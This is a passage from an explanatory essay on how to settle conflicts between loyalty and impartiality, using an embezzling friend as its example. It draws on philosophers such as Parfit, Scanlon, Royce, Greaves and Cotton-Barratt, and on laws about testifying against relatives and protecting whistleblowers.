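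Parfit saw this gap and considered a simpler revision, under which everyone would try to achieve everyone's loyal aims equally. Most people would do better if everybody followed it, but some wouldn't, such as the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants and can manage without the help of strangers. Parfit was addressing people who already have a moral view, and he thought he couldn't insist that the rich among them choose as if they didn't know who they were. He therefore argued only for the limited revision.

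Adams therefore thinks the argument misses the disagreements that matter most. When everyone's family gains from cooperation, no child can reasonably feel betrayed, so loyalty and impartial concern don't conflict very deeply. The conflict is harder to resolve when some families do better if everyone puts their own family first and others do worse. Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, adds that many of our duties to those close to us concern comparative goods, which are good to have only in comparison with what others have. If two parents each want their child to come top of the same class, no agreement can satisfy both.

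Group loyalty therefore gives a rich country a reason to join a treaty on fishing or carbon emissions, because its own citizens gain when foreigners fish or emit less. It gives the country no such reason to relieve a famine in a country that can do nothing for it. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will be fair. If an agreement between a rich country and a poor one produces 10 units of benefit, a division that gives the rich country 9 still leaves both better off than no agreement.

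### Covering for each other at work

Parfit's argument doesn't apply directly to the embezzling friend. Reporting the theft would be bad for your friend, and your colleagues' willingness to report their own friends wouldn't make up for that, because your friend is the one who has been caught.

A weaker version of Parfit's argument may apply before anyone has stolen anything. Suppose one of an office's twenty employees will embezzle money this year, and nobody knows who. If everyone covers for their friends, the thief avoids a loss worth 50, but the extra theft this encourages makes each employee lose 5. Any given friend of yours has a 1 in 20 chance of being the thief, so on average that friend gains 2.5 from the habit of covering up and loses 5. If you want your friends to do well, you should therefore prefer that everyone agree to report theft. Once you learn that your friend is the thief,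 the habit of covering up gives that friend a net gain of 45. Parfit's argument is stronger because it requires that each person is certain to do worse, whereas here someone who already suspected a friend would have reason to refuse the agreement. But if you did agree, your reasons for reporting your friend now include a promise you made partly for your friends' sake.

### Four tribes and a pasture

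Anna and Ben share the moral view that parents should put their own children first. Groups can also come into conflict because their moral views differ. *Negotiating Moral Conflicts*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, summarises *Moral Tribes* (2013), in which the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene wrote about this kind of conflict. Greene begins with the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's parable of herders who share a pasture and each gain by adding animals, until there is no grass left. He thinks people within a group can often solve this problem, partly because our moral sense evolved in ways that help us cooperate with members of our own group.

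Greene's parable, the tragedy of commonsense morality, has four tribes living around a forest. One tribe gives every family the same number of sheep on a common pasture, while another gives every family its own plot and lets families buy land from each other. A fire and heavy rain turn the forest into excellent grazing land, and all four tribes move in. One insists on managing the land jointly, another starts dividing it up, and they end up fighting, mainly because each tribe is trying to apply the rules it thinks are right rather than out of selfishness.

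Parfit's argument gives the tribes a reason to stop fighting if each of them loses more in the war than it can win, but no way to decide what to agree on. The tribe that believes in common pasture would see dividing the land into four as a victory for private plots, even though it looks like a neutral compromise.

Greene proposes that groups settle their disputes through utilitarianism, by choosing whatever produces the most happiness and the least suffering overall. He thinks happiness can serve as a "common currency" because everyone wants to be happy and to be treated well. He advises people to question their moral instincts, find out how policies work in practice, and avoid appealing to rights and duties, which he thinks leave no room for compromise. He also warns that people's sense of fairness tends to favour their own side. In a 1995 magazine poll, 85% of respondents said that someone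 who sued them and lost should pay their legal costs, but only 44% of those asked about suing and losing said they should pay the other side's.

A loyal tribe can object that this currency already favours the impartial side. Suppose one plan for the pasture gives your tribe 10 units of happiness and the neighbouring tribe none, while another gives your tribe 4 and the neighbours 12. A utilitarian chooses the second plan, by 16 to 10. If you count your own people's happiness three times, you choose the first, by 30 to 24. You and the utilitarian agree about how happy each plan would make everyone, but disagree about whether your own people's happiness counts for more. Greene's advice to avoid talk of duties strengthens the objection, because you would defend the extra weight by appealing to a duty to your own people. The advice would also rule out Euthyphro's argument, which appeals to justice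 rather than happiness, so the currency favours only one kind of impartiality.

Greene's reason for choosing happiness answers part of this objection. A tribe can see that suffering is bad without adopting another's customs or beliefs, so the currency isn't specific to any one tribe. He also asks only for small sacrifices and more generosity toward other tribes, which is less than a strict utilitarian would ask and easier for loyal people to accept. But that doesn't show that they should count everyone's happiness equally, because wanting your own people to be happy doesn't commit you to wanting the same for everyone else.

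Parfit's argument can sometimes give a reason for equal weights. Suppose that your tribe controls this pasture and the neighbours control another, where the same choice arises in reverse. If each tribe favours itself on its own land, yours gets 10 from the first pasture and nothing from the second. If both tribes count everyone equally, yours gets 4 from the first and 12 from the second. Each tribe then gets 16 in all, so even someone who cares only about their own tribe should prefer the impartial rule.

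Your tribe would do even better, getting 22, if you broke the rule while the neighbours kept it. The neighbours can work this out too, so they will want some assurance before they agree. Loyalty therefore gives you a reason to bind your own tribe to the rule if the neighbours will do the same, for example by accepting a penalty for breaking it. A tribe with no pasture has nothing to offer in return, so any reason to give it a share has to come from something other than loyalty to your own tribe.

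## Can rules about how to decide bind both sides?

A tribe that owns no pasture needs a rule that gives everyone a say, even those with nothing to trade. Philosophers have proposed several such rules for deciding, hoping that both loyal and impartial people can accept them.

A rule about how to decide can require consistency and still allow unfairness. "Allow your own friends only the exceptions you would allow other people's friends" rules out hypocrisy, but it would let coworkers cover up one another's misuse of money, at the owner's expense, as long as they all did the same for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a racist who believes that one race's wellbeing matters more than another's. He can apply his standard consistently as long as he thinks everyone ought to agree with it, including the people it harms. To protect those people, a rule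 about how to decide has to give weight to their objections.

### Impartial rules and partial lives

In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Brian Barry distinguished first-order impartiality, which means favouring nobody in everyday decisions, from second-order impartiality, which means living under rules that people could accept whoever they are. He thought justice requires only the second, so a father can spend his wages on his daughter instead of a needier child, as long as the courts and the tax office don't favour her too. According to *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, Barry used this distinction to argue that the familiar objections to act utilitarianism don't apply to his view. He also thought people could vote based on their controversial ideas about how to live, but not write those ideas into a constitution.

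Barry's view settles the case of the embezzling friend for anyone with an official role. A bookkeeper who hides the gap in the ledger is favouring a friend while applying the firm's rules, which the view forbids. For everyone else, the answer depends on whether the firm requires all staff to report theft or only managers and finance staff. Either rule could be impartial, so we need a further test to decide which one a firm should have.

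### What nobody could reasonably reject

Barry took that test from T. M. Scanlon, who applied it to morality in general, not just to justice. On Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". The people in this imaginary agreement know who they are and who their friends are. Unlike ordinary negotiators, they want to find terms that others with the same aim could accept. A tribe with no pasture therefore has as much power to object as any other.

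We can apply the test to the three rules about embezzling friends that a rule consequentialist would compare, by considering each person's objections to each rule. If the rule is never to report a friend, the employer can object that it has no protection from popular thieves, and a junior clerk can object that she may lose her job for something she didn't do. If the rule is to report a friend at once, the friend can object that he had no chance to put things right. If the rule gives him a few days to repay the money first, his objection is weak, because he can avoid being reported by returning what he already owes.

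Rule consequentialism, which adds up the effects on everyone, may also support the last rule, but Scanlon lets people object only on their own behalf. Suppose the firm has 10,000 shareholders, the theft costs each of them 10 cents, and reporting it could end your friend's career. If we compare objections one at a time, no shareholder has a strong one, so the test seems to support silence. The best reply is that shareholders are objecting to a general permission to hide theft, which could cost any of them a good deal, and not to one loss of 10 cents. The clerk's objection is stronger still, because she could lose as much as your friend and has done nothing wrong.

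The test is less helpful when the friend refuses to pay. You could object that denouncing someone you love is a heavy burden, and that the firm could hire better auditors instead. The firm could reply that no auditor can find everything. The tip jar and the stabbing are easy to decide, but for $1,000 the answer depends on how much weight it is reasonable to give friendship, which is what the loyal and the impartial already disagreed about.

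The result also depends on who takes part in the agreement. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" if only the views of a fixed group's members count and "open" if outsiders' views count too. An office's staff could agree, without any bias among themselves, to keep one another's secrets, but the owner, customers and job applicants might object. Sen criticized John Rawls for relying on closed impartiality. Rawls asked what principles the members of a society would choose if they didn't know their own place in it, but people who don't know whether they are rich or poor may still share their society's prejudices.

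### Loyalty to loyalty

Scanlon's test starts from what people owe to each other, and a loyal person may prefer one that starts from loyalty. Josiah Royce's *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908) defines loyalty as a person's willing devotion to a cause, and a cause as something that joins many people in a single life, such as a friendship, a family or a country. Royce thought that loyalty was the best thing in anyone's life, because it gives restless and divided people a single purpose, and that a housemaid could have it as much as a king. So when loyal people fight, they attack their enemies' loyalty, the best thing their enemies have. Royce concluded that you should be loyal to loyalty, by which he meant choosing and serving your own cause so that "there shall be more loyalty in the world rather than less".

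The principle rules out what Royce called predatory causes, which depend on destroying other people's loyalties. His examples include a feuding family, a pirate ship and an aggressive nation. Partialists had trouble explaining why two devoted pirates have no reason to help each other rob ships. Royce can say, without a separate theory of justice, that the pirates' devotion is admirable but their cause is not. He considers justice one aspect of loyalty because it consists in being faithful to the ties between people, including promises and truthfulness.

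Royce would not have approved of the embezzlement. He wrote that a dishonest financier whose act sets off a panic does far more harm to public confidence than to his direct victims. He also admired a friend who gave up a scholarly career rather than help his chief deceive the public. Your friend has weakened the trust that people at work depend on, and hiding the theft would weaken it further. But if you go straight to the manager, your colleagues may conclude that they can't trust their friends. Pressing your friend to confess is the loyal choice in Royce's sense, because it gives your friend a chance to become trustworthy again. If that fails, you have to judge whether loyalty to the office is deeper than loyalty to your friend, because Royce allows you to abandon a cause only for "some higher or deeper loyalty".

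Both sides have reason to hesitate over Royce's principle, which gives everyone the aim of bringing about as much loyalty as possible. It could require you to betray a friend to prevent two other betrayals, and few loyal people would agree to that. Impartialists will ask why loyalty should be the measure of everything else. Royce claimed that the worst thing about war was that it robbed the defeated of their causes, not that it killed and maimed them, but someone maimed for a cause he still believed in might reasonably disagree.

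The blog post *RR on a larger loyalty* (Up@dawn 2.0, 2022) quotes a simpler proposal from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who asked whether we could treat "justice" as a name for loyalty to a very large group, such as our fellow citizens, the human species or all living things. If so, your choice about the embezzling friend is between loyalty to one person and loyalty to everyone the theft affects. Rorty thought that moral progress comes from counting more and more people as "we", and that imagination and sympathy achieve this better than principles do. He said he didn't disagree with Royce's book but found it "neither original nor inspiring".

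Rondel (2015), in *Appraising Justice as Larger Loyalty*, objects that people can demand justice, and complain when they are treated unjustly, but can't demand loyalty. Loyalty, on his account, is an inclination of the heart, which nobody can produce on command. The objection is convincing if loyalty is a feeling, but less so if loyalty includes special obligations, since a friend can demand that you keep a promise however you feel about it. The firm's claim to its money seems to be of a third kind, because the firm can demand the $1,000 back even from a thief who never belonged to it or owed it loyalty.

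Rorty also doesn't explain how to choose between a small loyalty and a large one. The larger group can't always win, or you would never be allowed to put your friend first. *On Rorty*, an article on his treatment of such conflicts, argues that his appeals to sympathy work only because they rely on the rational arguments he wanted to replace. That seems right here. Imagining the clerk's distress might make you care about her, but it doesn't settle whether her interests outweigh your friend's.

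### Acting when you are unsure

You may find some truth on both sides and not know which is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they have proposed rules for deciding what to do without resolving the disagreement first. The rules start from your credence in each view, which is how likely you think it is to be correct. Most also use the view's choiceworthiness scores, which rate how good each option is if that view is correct.

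Suppose your credence is 0.6 in an impartial view and 0.4 in a view that puts loyalty first. On the impartial view, reporting your friend's theft is worth 10, staying silent 0, and pressing your friend to confess 8, allowing for the chance of refusal. On the loyalty view, the same options are worth 0, 20 and 14.

The simplest rule is to act on the view you find most likely, which philosophers call "my favourite theory". Here you would report your friend. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two problems with this rule in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019). It ignores how much is at stake, so a 51% credence in a view on which one option is slightly better would outweigh a 49% credence in a view on which that option is enormously worse. It also depends on how you count views. If your 0.6 consists of 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in Scanlon's theory, and both favour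 reporting, then the loyalty view is your favourite and the rule has you stay silent, even though you are just as confident as before that reporting is right.

A more popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats doubts about morality in the same way as doubts about the weather. Let *p* be your credence in the impartial view, *I* an option's score on that view, and *L* its score on the loyalty view. You should choose the option with the highest value of

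*p* × *I* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

The table gives the result, along with what happens if we halve all the loyalty view's scores.

| | Report | Stay silent | Press to confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial view (credence 0.6) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Loyalty view (credence 0.4) | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 6 | 8 | 10.4 |
| The same, with loyalty scores halved | 6 | 4 | 7.6 |

Pressing your friend to confess comes out best both times. Neither view ranks it first, but it loses little on the impartial view and keeps most of what matters on the loyalty view. Silence beats reporting on the original scores, but reporting beats silence when the loyalty scores are halved. If your friend has already refused to confess, only those two options remain, and your answer depends entirely on how you compare a point on one scale with a point on the other.

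The compromise wins only when the loyalty scores are between about a fifth and twice their values in the table. Below that range, reporting the theft immediately wins, and above it, saying nothing does. The result also depends on your credence in the impartial view. If an hour spent remembering your friend's kindness lowered that credence from 0.6 to 0.4, silence would win on the original scores, by 12 to 11.6.

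### A parliament of views

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt start from this idea in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024). With 100 delegates, the impartial view would have 60 and the loyalty view 40. If the majority decided, you would report your friend, just as you would if you followed your favourite theory.

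Bostrom's remedy was to have the delegates act as if a lottery decided the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If everyone then voted for their first choice, there would be a 60% chance of reporting and a 40% chance of silence, which is worth an average of 6 on the impartial view and 8 on the loyalty view. Pressing the friend to confess is worth 8 and 14 respectively, so both groups of delegates should vote for it. They can agree without comparing their scales, because each group needs only its own numbers.

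Real parliaments have rules about who can propose what and when to vote, and the imaginary one needs them too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore replace it with a bargain between the views and use a formula derived from the work of the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. If the disagreement point gives *I*₀ on the impartial view and *L*₀ on the loyalty view, you choose the option that makes this product as large as possible:

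(*I* − *I*₀)^*p* × (*L* − *L*₀)^(1 − *p*)

Suppose both views start from zero, the lowest score each could get here. Reporting and silence then each give a product of 0, because reporting adds nothing to the loyalty score and silence adds nothing to the impartial score. Pressing the friend to confess gives 8^0.6 × 14^0.4, or about 10. This compromise wins at any credence in the impartial view from 0.3 to 0.8, even if you may also choose by lottery. Halving the loyalty scores multiplies every product by the same amount, so it never changes the order.

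Much depends on the disagreement point, though, which is what happens if the views fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as one natural choice. Here that means staying silent, which is already the best outcome on the loyalty view, so there is no deal to make and you stay silent. If the theft would come out unless you prevented it, the disagreement point would favour the impartial view in the same way. The bargain is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that we have to pick a disagreement point that gives sensible answers, but loyal and impartial people are likely to disagree about which answers are sensible.

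If your friend refuses to confess, only two options remain, and bargaining from zero yields a lottery with a 60% chance of reporting and a 40% chance of silence. Hardly anyone would decide a friend's future by rolling dice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a similar worry about people who divide their donations between fighting poverty and helping animals because they are unsure which matters more. Bargaining can justify the division, but it treats a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good, and they doubt these donors would agree.

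Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a version in which each view gets a share of your resources in proportion to your credence. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses the simplest case, in which a woman with a credence of 0.6 in one view gives 60% of her donations to the charity it favours. This works well for money and time. You could divide your weekends between your friends and a soup kitchen, for example. But it doesn't work for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to report a theft.

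Bargaining between moral views could also cover several decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the reverse is true. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing the risk of extinction, because each decision then follows the view on which it matters more.

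Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a fault. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once, so a practical rule shouldn't give different answers depending on how we group them. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as the decisions are separate on every view. Such deals are also unfair to other people. You might keep quiet about your friend and make up for it on the impartial view by giving more to charity, but the clerk who lost her job would get nothing from the deal.

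### Views without a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness needs a way to compare scores across views, and there may not be one. A utilitarian can measure choices in units of happiness, but someone who thinks that betraying a friend is simply wrong has no obvious way to convert that wrong into units of happiness. The problem is worst when a view assigns huge scores. If you have a credence of 1% in a view on which reporting a friend scores −10,000, that view takes 100 points off the expected value of reporting, far more than anything else in the table. Your behaviour would then depend on a view that you think is almost certainly false, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

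One reply is to rescale each view's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every view. This keeps a view from dominating merely because its numbers are large. In the table, the gap is 10 on the impartial view and 20 on the loyalty view, so rescaling halves the loyalty scores. Pressing the friend to confess then scores highest, at 7.6, and reporting scores higher than silence.

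But an option that nobody would choose can then change the answer. Suppose you could also plant evidence on the clerk, which scores −50 on the impartial view and 15 on the loyalty view, both lower than the scores for silence. The gap on the impartial view is now 60, so we divide its scores by 6 to bring the gap back to 10. The expected values become 1 for reporting, 3.6 for pressing the friend and 4 for silence, so silence comes out best only because planting evidence was possible. Bargaining has the same fault if the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each view, since the worst outcome on the impartial view falls from 0 to −50 and silence wins again.

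Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same problem in a case about grant applications, one of which proposes injecting rats with random chemicals. They suggest ignoring any option that is worse on every view than some other option. This removes the plan to frame the clerk and restores the original result under both rules. But it doesn't show that the gaps are equal. Some decisions matter enormously on one view and hardly at all on another, and equalising the gaps hides that difference.

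In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. By 2024 they considered the question open. Neither rule has a clear advantage in the case of the embezzling friend. Expected choiceworthiness needs an exchange rate between the views, bargaining needs a starting point, and changing either one could change the answer.

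### Are these rules neutral?

Critics of theories like Barry's and Scanlon's suspect that the theorists have built their own values into the test. Thomas Nagel said this about Rawls. The people in Rawls's imaginary agreement don't know what they value in life, so they choose principles that leave everyone free to pursue their own goals. Those principles suit people who care most about independence better than people who value belonging to a close community, who are often the ones to whom loyalty matters most.

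Barry replied with an argument from scepticism. He asked people to admit that they can't be certain of their moral and religious beliefs, but not to give them up. If nobody can be certain how people should live, everyone has reason to refuse rules that rest on someone else's answer. Critics such as Charles Larmore objected that scepticism is one more controversial view, which many believers reject. Barry answered that scepticism only has to be a view nobody can reasonably reject, even if some people do reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this reply as fairly persuasive, since the claim that we aren't certain is easier to defend than any particular religion.

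But if we can't be certain that friends deserve priority, we can't be certain that everyone deserves an equal say either, and the test of reasonable rejection depends on that equal say. Barry's defense of the test is also circular, because it relies on what people could reasonably reject. He may be right that equality is the best place to start, but a loyal tribe can disagree without making a mistake in reasoning.

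Partialists have a better reason to accept these tests, because most of them already accept impartial limits on what loyal people may do to others. A partialist can therefore use Scanlon's test to decide what he may do to outsiders and still think that he visits his sick brother because they are brothers. Impartialists and partialists would disagree about why loyalty matters, but they would reject many of the same acts, including framing a clerk or giving a cousin a public job.

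Rules for moral uncertainty are neutral in that they weight each view by how likely you think it is, not by whom it favours. A loyal person might still dislike them. If Williams is right that consulting a moral principle before saving your wife is "one thought too many", then weighting her rescue by a probability is surely worse. This is a good reason not to calculate in an emergency, but a weaker one when you have a week to decide what to do about a theft and can see the case for both sides.

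### Choosing the rule for choosing

You may also be unsure which of these rules to follow. You might have some confidence in expected choiceworthiness, some in bargaining and a little in acting on your favourite theory. You then need another rule to combine them, and another if you doubt that one. Plant lists this regress among the open questions about bargaining between moral views.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, avoid the regress by denying that your doubts about morality affect what you ought to do. On their view, if loyalty matters more, you should protect your friend, however unsure you are. They may be right, but this doesn't help someone trying to find out whether loyalty matters more.

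The regress does no harm when the rules agree. Expected choiceworthiness, the parliament with its lottery, and bargaining from zero all favour pressing your friend to confess, on both sets of scores. You can act on that without knowing which rule is best. Someone who prefers to follow their favourite theory would report the theft at once, but they would lose only 2 points out of 10 by talking to the friend first. The rules no longer agree once the friend has refused to confess.

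Applying any rule eventually takes judgement. Nobody could even do arithmetic if they needed a further rule for applying each rule they used. So the regress shows that meta-rules can't replace judgement completely, not that they are useless. Two people who judge differently about loyalty may well judge differently about how to handle uncertainty.

People who have no doubts are even harder to bind. Euthyphro is certain that he should prosecute his father, so every rule for acting under uncertainty implies that he should go ahead. If his relatives are equally sure that he is wrong, the same rules imply that they should stop him. A test like Scanlon's might bind both sides, but only if they want to live on terms that the other could accept. Barry didn't think this was a defect. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, quotes him as calling it absurd to demand that a theory of justice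 "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and make them behave justly whatever they believe. A court can at least make people obey a ruling they still think is wrong.

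## When should the conflict be settled by politics and law?

A judge who orders a son to testify against his father needs a better justification than her own view that fairness matters more than loyalty, because the son disagrees and may have thought about it as carefully as she has. She can say that the country needed one rule for such cases and adopted it by a procedure that gave him as much say as anyone else.

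The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron built a theory of politics on this kind of answer. It starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics. As Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* describes them, people in modern societies feel the need for a common framework or course of action but disagree about what it should be. Both conditions hold for testimony against relatives. If each judge applied her own view of family loyalty, a thief's chance of conviction would depend on which judge he got, and families wouldn't know what they could safely tell each other. Politics is suited to the part of the conflict where people have to live with each other's answers, but nobody needs a common rule about whether you should spend Saturday with your brother or at a soup kitchen.

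### Consensus, truce and majority vote

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that free people will keep disagreeing about morality even if they are all intelligent and sincere, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and they have had different experiences. He concluded that a state may use force against its citizens only under a constitution whose essential parts they could all reasonably be expected to endorse.

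Groups can accept the same constitution for different reasons. In what Rawls called a modus vivendi, or truce, each group complies only because it would lose too much by fighting. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had at best a truce, since each side thought rulers should uphold the true faith and would have suppressed the other if it could. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the constitution for its own moral reasons, and keeps doing so even if it becomes strong enough to win a fight.

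Greene's four tribes could divide their pasture on either basis. A truce is easier to reach, but a tribe that later doubles in size will want new terms.

Waldron doubts that people agree even on a constitution's essentials, because they disagree about justice as much as they do about religion. He therefore favors majority vote as a fair way to decide. He argues that it gives each person's view equal weight in selecting the group's view, and that this "is a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber, 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*). Handing the question to a court doesn't avoid voting, because appeal judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote (Waldron, 2014, *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*).

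On this view, a law can be legitimate and still be wrong. Suppose 55% of voters want sons to testify against their fathers and 45% don't. If a son in the minority could ignore the law whenever he thought it mistaken, his opinion would count for more than those of the people who outvoted him. That gives him a reason to obey even if the majority is wrong, though perhaps not a conclusive one. He could refuse to testify and go to prison, much as Shi She accepted the penalty for sparing his own father, and losing the vote wouldn't mean he had misjudged what he owed his father.

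The philosopher David Estlund finds a tension between two of Waldron's views: that political authority should be justifiable to each person, and that reasonable disagreement is everywhere in politics. If a reasonable objection were enough to defeat a justification, no government would have authority, because people can reasonably object to majority rule too. Waldron could reply that a government can justify its authority to someone who still has a reasonable objection. This is plausible, but he would then have to explain which objections a vote may override and why the son's is one of them.

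Majority rule also works badly when people vote as loyal members of a group. Suppose a town of 60 hill families and 40 valley families is building ten playgrounds. If the town votes on each site separately and every family supports its own side, the hill gets all ten, even though every vote counts equally. One remedy is to let judges strike down such decisions. According to *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Waldron thinks this is undemocratic because nobody elected the judges, while Ronald Dworkin thinks it can be democratic if the judges promote the equality that justifies voting. As long as the judges don't all come from the hill, Dworkin's view protects the valley better.

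Latham-Gambi objects that Waldron's emphasis on disagreement hides how fragile political communities are. The valley families will probably accept losing a vote only as long as they think of the town as theirs too. If so, a procedure for settling conflicts between loyalties depends on a wider loyalty to the community that uses it.

### Fair institutions and partial people

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel thinks people have both impartial and personal reasons, and he uses Scanlon's test to ask which political systems do justice to both. Cohen (1993) explains in a review of the book that a system is legitimate if nobody can reasonably object that it gives his interests too little weight or demands too much of him for the sake of others. Nagel's solution is a moral division of labour, in which institutions carry out most of our impartial duties and leave us room to be partial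 in our own lives.

Suppose a mother earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 in tax, some of which goes to schools and hospitals for other people's children. She can then throw her daughter a birthday party without asking which child in the city needs the money most. She couldn't have provided the schools on her own, and she doesn't have to rely on other parents' generosity, because they pay tax too. In an exchange with Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler defends this division of labour between institutions and individuals as a way to accommodate different values, and denies that it is a way to justify acquisitiveness. The mother may spend what is left after tax on her daughter, but she can't use her daughter as an excuse to evade tax.

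Like Nagel, Barry combines impartial rules with room for partiality in people's own lives, but Nagel worries more about whether people would support the rules. The mother is still partial when she votes, and may well vote for lower taxes and a better school on her own street. Nagel thought democratic politics encouraged people to treat public institutions as a means to private ends. He also thought that capitalism, which he preferred to any alternative, produced large inequalities that children inherit and that nobody could defend from an impartial standpoint.

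Nagel hoped people would come to hold society responsible for the inequalities it allows as well as those it causes. A government that leaves large fortunes untaxed would then have to justify that choice against every feasible alternative. Cohen objects that Nagel gives few examples of institutions that strike the right balance, and wonders whether the idea of what people can reasonably reject has any definite content.

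The division is hardest to maintain within families, because parents who pay for a tutor are acting out of love but also putting their child ahead of other people's. Seglow (2017), in *Parental partiality and justice*, describes two ways to reconcile parents' partiality with equality. The first gives parents a right only to a certain kind of valuable relationship with their children, which would cover bedtime stories but perhaps not school fees. The second treats justice as one of the limits on what a good parent may do. Either could demand more than many parents would accept, so even fair institutions would leave parents with some of the conflict.

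Hardly any institutions exist to take over the impartial duties between countries. No world government taxes the rich to pay for schools in poor countries, so the mother can't say that she has already paid her share. Nagel also doubted that any arrangement between the world's rich and poor could pass his test. Suppose a billion people live on $50,000 a year and five billion on $2,000. If the rich gave up 10% of their income, the poor would have $3,000 each, a fifteenth of what the rich had left. Equalizing incomes would give everyone $10,000, but the rich would lose 80% of their income. The poor could reasonably reject the first plan and the rich the second, and every plan in between may also be one that at least one side could reasonably reject. That wouldn't excuse the rich, because the present arrangement fails the test as well.

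Nagel's 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice* argues that people owe each other economic justice only if they live under the same state, and that they owe everyone else basic humanitarian help. Rich countries would owe less on this view than if economic justice applied worldwide, but what people owe each other would depend heavily on borders that most of them had no say in drawing.

### Where laws draw the line

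Legislators and courts have had to decide exactly when loyalty excuses someone from a duty to the public. The problem is especially clear when the state wants a witness to testify against someone they love.

| Law | Who is exempt | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, after *Trammel v. United States* (1980) | The defendant's spouse, who can refuse to testify | Doesn't cover crimes against the spouse or the couple's children; parents and siblings generally have no exemption |
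| England and Wales, Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 | The defendant's spouse, whom the prosecution usually can't compel | Doesn't cover violence against the spouse or a child under 16, or sexual offences against a child under 16 |
| Germany, Code of Criminal Procedure, section 52 | Fiancés, spouses, parents, children, siblings and some other relatives, who can refuse to testify | No exception for serious crimes |
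| China, Criminal Procedure Law as revised in 2018 | Spouses, parents and children, whom a court can't force to attend the trial | They still have a duty to give evidence to investigators |

A German mother can therefore refuse to testify against a son accused of murder, while an American mother in a federal court generally can't refuse even if her son is accused of a lesser crime such as fraud. None of these exemptions covers friends, perhaps because courts can check a marriage or a birth certificate more easily than a friendship. The exemptions also only allow people to stay silent, so a wife who chooses to testify still commits a crime if she lies.

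German law goes further for crimes that haven't happened yet. Anyone who learns of certain serious planned crimes has to report them, but someone who fails to report a relative escapes punishment if she made a serious effort to stop him. This is close to Huang's reading of Confucius, on which a good son tries to change his father's mind instead of reporting him. But the German rule doesn't protect her if the relative was planning one of the gravest crimes, such as murder or hostage-taking.

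Chinese emperors once turned the moral of the stolen sheep into law. An edict of 66 BC exempted children who hid their parents, and wives who hid their husbands, from punishment. The Tang dynasty's code of 653 protected a wider circle of relatives and made it a capital crime for children to accuse their parents, but it didn't protect people who concealed treason. The modern rule is much narrower. It lets the son of a sheep thief stay away from the trial, but investigators can still question him, and the criminal law has no general exemption for relatives who hide an offender. The rule can also harm the person it seems to protect. At the politician Bo Xilai's trial in 2013, the prosecution used his wife's recorded evidence, and he couldn't question her because she declined to attend. China's legislature put another revision of the procedure law on its five-year plan in 2023, so the 2018 wording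 may change.

Whistleblower laws protect people who speak up. The main European example, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards for member states. It protects people from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing they learned about through work, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work. Firms with 50 or more workers must have a confidential reporting channel and an impartial person to follow up reports. Governments must encourage workers to use that channel first if the firm can deal with the problem and the workers don't fear retaliation, but workers may go straight to the authorities.

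The directive puts the public's interest above loyalty to an employer, but it doesn't require anyone to report. It covers only fraud against the EU's budget and certain breaches of EU law in areas such as public contracts, financial services, product safety and the environment. Your friend's $1,000 would probably fall outside it unless the money came from an EU grant or national law went further, as the directive allows. Countries can let authorities close cases that are clearly minor. The directive doesn't change legal and medical confidentiality or national rules of criminal procedure, so a German sister can still refuse to testify.

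The directive also can't stop your friend from ending the friendship, because it covers only retaliation in a work-related context. Even at work, the protection is imperfect. About 150 countries have some legal protection for whistleblowers, but many people who expose corruption still suffer retaliation, according to Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026). The European Commission is evaluating the directive, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission.

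Public officials have much less room for loyalty. A US federal statute of 1967 forbids them to appoint or promote relatives, including first cousins and in-laws, in an agency where they serve or that they control. It applies even if the relative is the best candidate and the job is minor. But the statute doesn't mention friends, and in 2017 the Justice Department concluded that it didn't prevent the president from appointing his son-in-law to the White House staff.

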